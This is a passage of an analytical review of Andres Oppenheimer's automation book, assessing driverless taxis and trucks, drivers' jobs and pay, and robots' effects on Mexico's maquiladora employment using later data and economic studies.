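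Fares have not collapsed so far. In 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, about 31% more than the $15.58 average for Uber. There is also little sign of a profit. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million. Expansion is expensive, and a mature service might do better. For now, investors are paying for Waymo's growth in the hope of the savings Oppenheimer described.

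Oppenheimer thinks that unions and governments can delay driverless vehicles but not stop them. He argues that if a country bans driverless trucks, its goods will become much more expensive than imports from countries with cheaper transport. The size of the difference depends on how much trucking adds to the price. If trucking accounts for 5% of a product's price and the driver for 40% of the trucking cost, a ban keeps the price about 2% higher. That could matter to an exporter with thin margins, but few shoppers would notice.

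The argument is weaker still for taxis, because nobody can import a taxi ride. A city that refuses robotaxis may pay more for transport, but it doesn't lose its passengers to a city that allows them. Oppenheimer himself mentions that taxi drivers in Buenos Aires delayed Uber. Resistance has grown along with the fleets. Semana's *Robotaxis tendrían monitoreo humano y límites en EE. UU* (2026) describes proposals and concerns in Minneapolis, San Diego and Austin. Waymo already carries passengers in two of those cities despite local opposition.

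### Trucks

Oppenheimer expected motorways to be among the first places with driverless vehicles. He quotes a forecast by Matthias Kässer, a McKinsey analyst, that more than a third of trucks on the road would be fully autonomous by 2025. Robotaxis came years before driverless trucks. A motorway has no pedestrians and few junctions, but a loaded truck at full speed needs about 160 metres to stop, so it has to recognise an obstacle much further away than a city taxi does.

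Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, at the request of the truck's manufacturer, it put an observer back in the driver's seat, although the observer wasn't there to drive. In October 2026, some self-driving trucks in Texas had no backup driver, according to Mogg's *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (2026). FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in the state.

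Driverless trucking is still tiny compared with Kässer's forecast. Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). Four or five long-haul drivers cover about that distance in a year. A third of America's tractor-trailers would be around a million trucks. *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (FleetOwner, 2026) reports that the freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system, and that the manufacturer Roush aims to be building them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora has also made the equipment cheaper and designed it to last a million miles. These changes may matter more than the orders, because the number of carriers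 that buy the system will depend on its cost per mile.

Lior Ron, another of Otto's co-founders, made the most optimistic forecast for truckers. He told The New York Times that an owner-driver limited to eight hours of driving a day could sleep while the truck carried on, doubling or tripling its output. But American drivers may drive for 11 hours before they have to rest (Fung, 2026, *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*). Even a truck that never stopped would therefore cover only about 2.2 times the distance.

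The advantage also depends on the route. Houston is 240 miles from Dallas, so a human driver can make the round trip in one shift. In October 2025 Aurora opened a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso. A round trip takes a lone driver at least two days, but a driverless truck could do it in one.

Oppenheimer noted that drivers who don't own their trucks would probably lose their jobs, which Ron had left out. Owners might not keep the gains either, because competition will push freight rates down if every truck can carry twice as much. Wade Dowden, a 32-year-old trucker Oppenheimer quotes from the same newspaper, didn't expect trucks to carry a sleeping driver at all. He expected companies to pay people only for the last few miles into a city, and said that nobody would get a raise for that. So far, driverless services have concentrated on the long stretches between cities, as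 Dowden expected.

### Drivers' jobs and pay

The number of trucking jobs has grown since the book came out. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.8 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2018 and just over 2 million in May 2024. Their median pay rose from $43,680 to $57,440, an increase of about 5% after inflation. Aurora had not started its driverless service by then, so these figures don't measure its effect, but they do rule out the rapid collapse that Kässer's forecast implied. According to Fung, companies were still complaining of an acute shortage of drivers in October 2026, and diesel had risen 62% since late February. Fuel prices, demand for freight and the tighter federal rules on foreign drivers' licences introduced in 2025 affect truckers far more than a few driverless routes in Texas do.

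Well before robotaxis arrived, taxi drivers had lost business to Uber and Lyft, whose cars still had human drivers. Oppenheimer cites a 2016 Los Angeles Times report that taxi trips had fallen by 30% in Los Angeles in the three years since those services appeared, and by 66% in San Francisco.

Oppenheimer contrasts this with *Drivers of Disruption?* (2017), in which Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American cities between 2009 and 2015. They found that Uber's arrival reduced the earnings of conventional taxi drivers by about 10% but did not significantly change their number, while self-employed drivers earned more. Oppenheimer objects that a study of the past couldn't account for Uber's plan to replace its own drivers. He is right, but the study still suggests looking first at drivers' pay, which competition may lower long before it eliminates their jobs.

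Khosrowshahi told Oppenheimer that demand would grow and that robots would never meet all of it. He said Uber accounted for 0.5% of the miles driven in the United States and planned to reach 30%. With that sixtyfold increase, human drivers could have as much work as in 2018 even if robots took 98% of the business. Uber hasn't grown that much, but its trips worldwide roughly doubled between 2018 and 2024. The number of people driving or delivering for it rose from 3.9 million at the end of 2018 to more than eight million in 2025. Oppenheimer had expected self-driving taxis to start eliminating large numbers of these jobs soon.

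Waymo is still too small to have much effect on driving jobs nationally. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, its estimated 640,000 weekly rides would require about 8,000 drivers, more than half of them in California. Some passengers might otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, so the number of jobs displaced is probably lower.

The effect could be larger in particular cities. A union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo is pushing down their pay (Landymore, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, 2026), and drivers there have asked legislators to protect their work (La Nación, *Guerra contra los autos autónomos*, 2026). Waymo has just over 200 cars in Atlanta. If they are as busy as those in California, they give about 5,000 rides a day, so some loss of income is plausible. But drivers could also earn less because Uber changed what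 it pays per trip or because more people signed up to drive. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare drivers' earnings in Atlanta with those in similar cities without robotaxis, as Frey and his colleagues did for Uber.

Khosrowshahi has since become less reassuring. In September 2025 he said that robotaxis could displace drivers in 10 to 15 years and called this "a big, big societal question", according to a Business Insider report relayed by Slashdot in *Uber CEO Says Robotaxis Could Displace Drivers in 10 To 15 Years*. His new date is between 2035 and 2040. Petropoulos (2025), in *The Driverless Future is Coming. Will a Safety Net Follow?*, argues that legislators could use that time to set up protection for affected workers.

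## Mexico's assembly plants and the risk to Latin America

A maquiladora is a plant in Mexico that imports parts duty-free, assembles or processes them, and exports the product, usually to the United States. The Mexican government created the system in 1965, and the first plant opened in Ciudad Juárez, across the border from Texas. Women held more than half of maquiladora jobs in 1990, compared with 19% of all manufacturing jobs, according to *Automation, Economic Shocks, and Infant Mortality* (Diaz-Gutierrez, 2025). The work is mostly repetitive and pays less than other factory work. Oppenheimer expected robots to take this kind of work first, but he began discussing Mexico's plants quite late.

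### How the warning developed

In a May 2015 column, Oppenheimer defended the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States was negotiating with 11 other countries. Critics feared that it would send American jobs to low-wage countries. He replied that robots, which kept getting cheaper and needed no raises or holidays, were a larger threat to jobs worldwide than imports from Vietnam, Malaysia or Mexico. He added that many occupations in Latin America would face the same threat, but he presented Mexico mainly as a country that Americans wrongly blamed.

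In a January column, Oppenheimer (2017) wrote that factory jobs were very unlikely to return from Mexico to the United States, and that robots would do the work if they did. He relied on a Ball State University study that attributed 88% of recent American factory job losses to technology. The study calculated how many workers the factories would have needed at their old productivity, and attributed the difference from the actual number to productivity growth. But productivity can grow without automation. The economist Susan Houseman has pointed out that much of the measured growth came from the computer industry, where the statistics count a faster computer as more output. Moving work to Mexico can also raise a US factory's measured productivity, so the method doesn't separate the effects of robots and trade as neatly as Oppenheimer suggested.

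Oppenheimer's book has very little about Mexican factories. The factory half of chapter 8 never mentions maquiladoras, and Mexico appears there only twice, in a list of robot densities and in a passage about engineers in China and Mexico solving problems together in virtual reality. Oppenheimer writes that China and other manufacturing countries must automate to keep exporting at competitive prices or drop out of the market. But he also writes that cheaper robots let multinationals leave China for places closer to their customers, which for companies selling to Americans could well mean Mexico.

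While promoting the book in 2019, Oppenheimer told the annual meeting of Concamin, the confederation of Mexican industrial chambers, in León that robots would affect China and Mexico more than any other countries. He said that the United States and Germany depended more on services, and that robots start with routine, predictable manual work in car, textile and other factories. Portal Automotriz (2019) reports that he said Mexico had "a big problem" because China was automating at full speed and Mexico wasn't.

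In an interview with Americas Quarterly, Oppenheimer extended the warning to the rest of Latin America. He said he could count on one hand the presidents who had understood him when he raised this "tsunami that's on their doorsteps". He gave the example of a $20 million brewery in Argentina, which had pleased President Mauricio Macri until he learned that it would employ only 22 people.

### Why low wages give limited protection

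Mexican workers can lose jobs to robots in two ways. A company can automate its plant in Mexico, or robots in the United States can make it worthwhile to produce there instead. Economists call the second case reshoring, which means moving production from a low-wage country back to the company's home country. The term often also covers plants that companies would otherwise have built in Mexico.

Low wages slow the first process. The Wilson Quarterly's *While Negotiators Talk NAFTA, Mexicans Grapple with Automation* (2018) put the average pay of car-parts workers at about $2 an hour in Mexico and $20 in the United States. A welding robot cost less than $50,000, or about $130,000 once installed in a factory, and lasted ten years. If it replaced three people who each worked 2,400 hours a year, it would save $144,000 a year in the United States and pay for itself in 11 months, ignoring running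 costs. In Mexico it would save $14,400 a year and take nine years to pay for itself.

The same robot's cost, spread over its ten years of use, is about $1.81 for each hour of work it replaces. It saves 19 cents an hour when it replaces a Mexican worker and $18.19 when it replaces an American worker. A plant in Mexico therefore has little reason to buy the robot, and an American company gains far more by installing it at home.

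Imagine a product that takes ten hours of labour, with another $30 for transport and coordination if it comes from Mexico. If people do all the work, labour and transport cost $50 from Mexico, while labour in the United States costs $200. Robots that can do some of the hours change the comparison:

| Hours robots can do | Made in the US with robots | Made in Mexico by hand | Made in Mexico with robots |
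|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $200 | $50 | $50 |
| 8 of 10 | $54 | $50 | $48 |
| 9 of 10 | $36 | $50 | $48 |

Once robots can do nine of the ten hours of work, production moves north even though Mexican wages are still a tenth of American ones. Lower wages save only $18 on the remaining hour, which doesn't cover the $30 for transport. If two hours still need people, Mexico stays slightly cheaper. Maquiladoras therefore depend heavily on the tasks robots still do badly, such as fitting cables.

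A tariff can change which option is cheapest. The 2017 column mentions Trump's idea of a 35% tax on Mexican imports, which would raise the price of the $50 product to $67.50. That is still far below $200, so the tax wouldn't bring the work back to human workers. But it is above the $54 the product costs when robots do eight of the ten hours. On these assumptions, Oppenheimer was right that work returning from Mexico would go mostly to robots.

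The air-conditioning company Carrier accepted subsidies in 2016 to keep production in the United States. It then invested in automation, which reduced its need for production workers on both sides of the border with Mexico, according to *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production* (Boix, González-Rostani and Owen, 2026).

Another reason American companies tend to automate at home, according to Faber (2020) in *Robots and Reshoring*, is that the specialists who install robots, and who account for much of the cost, are easier to find in the United States than in Mexico.

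### Too many robots or too few

Oppenheimer told the industrialists in León that robots endangered Mexico's jobs and that Mexico was buying too few of them. Both claims can be true. A plant that buys robots may lay off some workers, but one that doesn't may lose its orders to a cheaper automated competitor and lay off everyone. Eric Palencia, whose company Integra Automation designs robot lines in San Luis Potosí, made the same argument to The Wilson Quarterly, saying that without automation, "we are just a country of cheap labor."

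The figures Oppenheimer gave in León were forecasts for 2019, and both were too high. China installed about 140,000 robots that year and Mexico about 4,600. The gap he described has widened since:

| | Oppenheimer's forecast for 2019 | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 210,000 | 295,000 | 354,000 |
| Mexico | 6,000 | 5,600 | Under 5,200 |
| Chinese robots per Mexican robot | 35 | 53 | About 68 |

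The 2024 figures come from Mora Velázquez (2026), in *El primer empleado*, and the 2025 figures come from the IFR, which notes that Mexico's purchases have fallen for three years in a row. Comparing totals exaggerates Mexico's lag, because China has many more factory workers. Boix and his colleagues put Mexico's robot density at about 59, roughly a third of China's. But in 2015 it was two-thirds of China's, according to the figures in Oppenheimer's book.

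Mexico's robots are mostly in car plants, not in the simplest assembly work. The car industry bought 63% of those installed in 2024, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025), which leaves about 2,100 for all other factories. BMW planned its San Luis Potosí plant with 1,500 people and 500 robots, a density more than 50 times the national average. Brazil is catching up with Mexico. Its installations rose by 38% in 2025 to almost 4,300, and the federation thinks investments by Chinese carmakers probably caused the increase.

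Oppenheimer presented Mexico's small purchases of robots as a failure to prepare, but for many plants buying few made sense because a robot would take nine years to pay for itself. The country is still at risk, since a plant can be right not to buy a robot and still lose its work to a factory in Ohio. The long payback period suggests that warning factory owners will change little unless robots become cheaper for them or workers more expensive.

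### What studies of Mexican jobs have found

Faber's study is the most direct test of the reshoring argument. He divided Mexico into 1,805 commuting zones and tracked the share of working-age people in private-sector jobs from 1990 to 2015. He estimated each zone's exposure to American robots from its maquiladora employment in 1990, the number of robots each US industry added, and that industry's dependence on Mexican imports.

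For example, suppose an American industry adds 100,000 robots and its imports from Mexico equal 2% of its output. Faber's method counts 2,000 of those robots as competing with Mexican workers. If the industry's maquiladoras employ 100,000 people, that is 20 robots per thousand employees. A zone with 5% of its workers in those plants then has an exposure of one robot per thousand workers.

Each one-unit increase in this measure reduced growth in a zone's employment rate by 0.58 percentage points per decade. Average exposure was 0.30, so the average loss was 0.17 points per decade, or about 0.43 over the 25 years. Faber calculates that this amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs across Mexico, slightly more than one for each robot installed in the United States. Exports and the number of export plants also fell, which supports reshoring as the explanation. The effect appeared only after 2000,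 when American factories were buying many more robots.

Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Faber used robot purchases in European countries, in his case to guard against the influence of conditions in Mexico. He also allowed for Chinese competition, computers and the tariff cuts under NAFTA, the 1994 free-trade agreement. The effect held when he left out any single industry, and the exposed zones had not been doing worse before 1990. The national total is less certain than the local effect, because it assumes that the rest of Mexico gained little from cheaper goods.

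*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, a World Bank study by Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, found a weaker effect on jobs. It used records of each Mexican municipality's exports from 2004 to 2014. One more robot per thousand American workers reduced growth in Mexico's exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. The actual increase in robots was about half that, which implies a reduction of a little over 3%. Total wage employment didn't fall. Manufacturing jobs disappeared in areas where the work was easy to automate, but other areas gained them.

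These gains are plausible because a company that sells more because of its robots also needs more of the parts it still buys abroad. Faber cites an earlier cross-country study by Artuc and others in which robots in rich countries increased imports from poorer ones on average, although the result did not hold for the United States. On present evidence, American robots probably did reduce Mexican exports, and the jobs most like maquiladora work suffered. Studies disagree on whether Mexico as a whole lost jobs.

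The evidence on robots inside Mexico is also mixed. Faber found no clear effect on employment, but Artuc and his colleagues found that local automation harmed local workers. Brambilla, César and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Robots in Latin America*, also found harm in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico between 2004 and 2016. Unemployment and informal work worsened in the districts most exposed to robots relative to less exposed ones, and robots mainly replaced formal salaried jobs. If Mexico follows Oppenheimer's advice to buy more robots, some workers will probably be worse off.

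More recent papers examine how the job losses affected people. Diaz-Gutierrez estimates that an average increase in American robots raised infant mortality in exposed parts of Mexico by 0.17 to 0.19 deaths per thousand births, or a little over 1%. Mothers lost employer-provided health care along with their jobs, and he found no effect among women who had insurance. Boix and his colleagues found that exposed areas had lower wages and employment, more homicides and organised crime, and more votes for left-wing populists.

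These papers use much the same measure of exposure as Faber, so they would share any flaw in it. Faber found larger job losses among men, while Diaz-Gutierrez found significant losses only among women. This difference matters for Oppenheimer's warning because anyone planning a retraining programme needs to know which workers need it.

### Maquiladora employment since 2018

Since 2007, Mexico's statistics have counted maquiladoras together with the other exporters in a programme called IMMEX. Employment at IMMEX plants grew from about three million in 2018, when the book came out, to roughly 3.2 million in 2023.

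The decline came later, as El Economista's *El personal ocupado en empresas IMMEX acumula 30 meses seguidos de caídas* (2026) reported in August 2026. It counted 30 consecutive months of year-on-year falls in employment, which puts the start around the beginning of 2024. The fall slowed from 1.5% in May to 0.4% in July. Employment rose 0.1% in August, the first rise of the year, according to Vanguardia's *Después de siete caídas seguidas en 2026, personal ocupado de la Industria* (2026). Total employment is probably still at or slightly above its 2018 level.

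Robots in Mexico can explain only a small part of the job losses at its export plants. Mexican factories installed about 10,800 robots in 2024 and 2025 combined. Mariano Bueno, a union representative at Volkswagen's plant in Puebla, told The Wilson Quarterly that each robot there eliminated three or more jobs. If every new robot eliminated three, about 32,000 jobs would have been lost, or 1% of the export-plant workforce. Robot purchases were also falling while the plants were cutting jobs.

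Large-scale reshoring doesn't fit the evidence well either. El Economista reports that the IMMEX sector grew by 18% in 2025 and produced 66.1% of Mexico's goods exports. If American robots were taking over its work, its exports should have weakened. One explanation for growth with fewer workers is that the plants now make more expensive products, such as computer servers. Vanguardia's *Bajó personal ocupado del sector manufacturero de México* (2026) reports that factory employment generally fell in May 2026, except in electronics.

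Nearshoring, or moving production closer to the main market, probably accounts for some of the earlier growth. The United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018, and some companies moved work from China to Mexico. The tariffs partly shielded Mexico from the automated Chinese competition that Oppenheimer had warned about. By 2023 Mexico had overtaken China as the largest source of American imports.

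Trump's tariffs on Mexican products began in 2025, after the decline had started, so they could have prolonged it but didn't start it. Employment in transport equipment, which includes cars, was down 4.5% in May 2026, more than twice the fall in manufacturing as a whole. Cars were a main target of the tariffs, but carmakers also buy most of Mexico's robots, so this figure alone doesn't show how much of the fall was due to tariffs and how much to robots. Palabra's *Tariffs vs. Robots* reports that many factories have stayed in Mexico despite the tariffs, partly because moving them would cost so much.

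Wages are another likely cause. The government raised the minimum wage along the northern border, where many maquiladoras are, from 88 pesos a day in 2018 to 441 in 2026, or about $3 an hour. Most workers already earned more than the old minimum, so average pay rose much less. At a wage of $3 an hour, the welding robot would pay for itself in about six years instead of nine. Higher pay gives companies a reason to hire fewer people or move elsewhere, and it also makes Oppenheimer's forecast of automation more likely to come true.

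Companies also face uncertainty about the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA in 2020. The agreement scheduled a joint review for July 2026. Unless all three governments agree to extend it, they must review it every year until it expires in 2036. This uncertainty can lead a company to postpone a new plant even if it isn't buying robots.

### Protecting people rather than jobs

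In León, Oppenheimer praised China for protecting people rather than jobs, by which he meant letting factories automate and helping their workers adapt. He acknowledged that this was easier for a dictatorship, which can close a factory and move its workers. But China is an odd model for helping workers, because in Dongguan, his book's own example, the newspaper celebrated the layoffs.

More practically, he proposes technical education. In the book he admires Germany's apprenticeships and a robotics school he visited in Seoul as ways to train the technicians he expects factories to need. He also thinks such work needs more prestige, and repeats a suggestion from the staffing company Manpower that a television series could do for factory technicians what *CSI* did for forensic science.

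These skills are in some demand in Mexico. An instructor at the robot maker KUKA's training centre in San Luis Potosí told The Wilson Quarterly that work with robots often paid 30% more than other assembly jobs. Customers hired away so many of Integra's employees that Palencia started a 40-hour course to train more. But a plant needs far fewer technicians than the assemblers its robots replace, so training can't get all of those assemblers technician jobs. At Volkswagen in Puebla, the union tried to find displaced workers other jobs, even ones serving food in the cafeteria.

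Oppenheimer also wants governments to plan ahead. In the Americas Quarterly interview, he named Iván Duque, then Colombia's president, as one of the few leaders with a strategy, which was to promote cultural industries. That strategy seems unlikely to help many assembly workers.

Mexico has done more to train workers than to protect them. Since 2013 it has had a version of Germany's dual system, which combines school with work in a company. In 2019 it began paying young people to train with employers for up to a year if they were neither working nor studying. Plan México, the industrial strategy President Claudia Sheinbaum launched in 2025, aims to train another 150,000 professionals and technicians a year and to create 1.5 million jobs in specialised manufacturing and other strategic industries.

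These programmes mostly serve people at the start of their careers. Oppenheimer told Americas Quarterly about a parking-lot clerk who loses her job to an automatic cashier overnight and "only has 24 hours to reinvent herself". Mexico has no national unemployment insurance that would give her more time. Diaz-Gutierrez's results suggest that a maquiladora worker with a baby may need to keep her health cover after a layoff more urgently than she needs a course in robotics.
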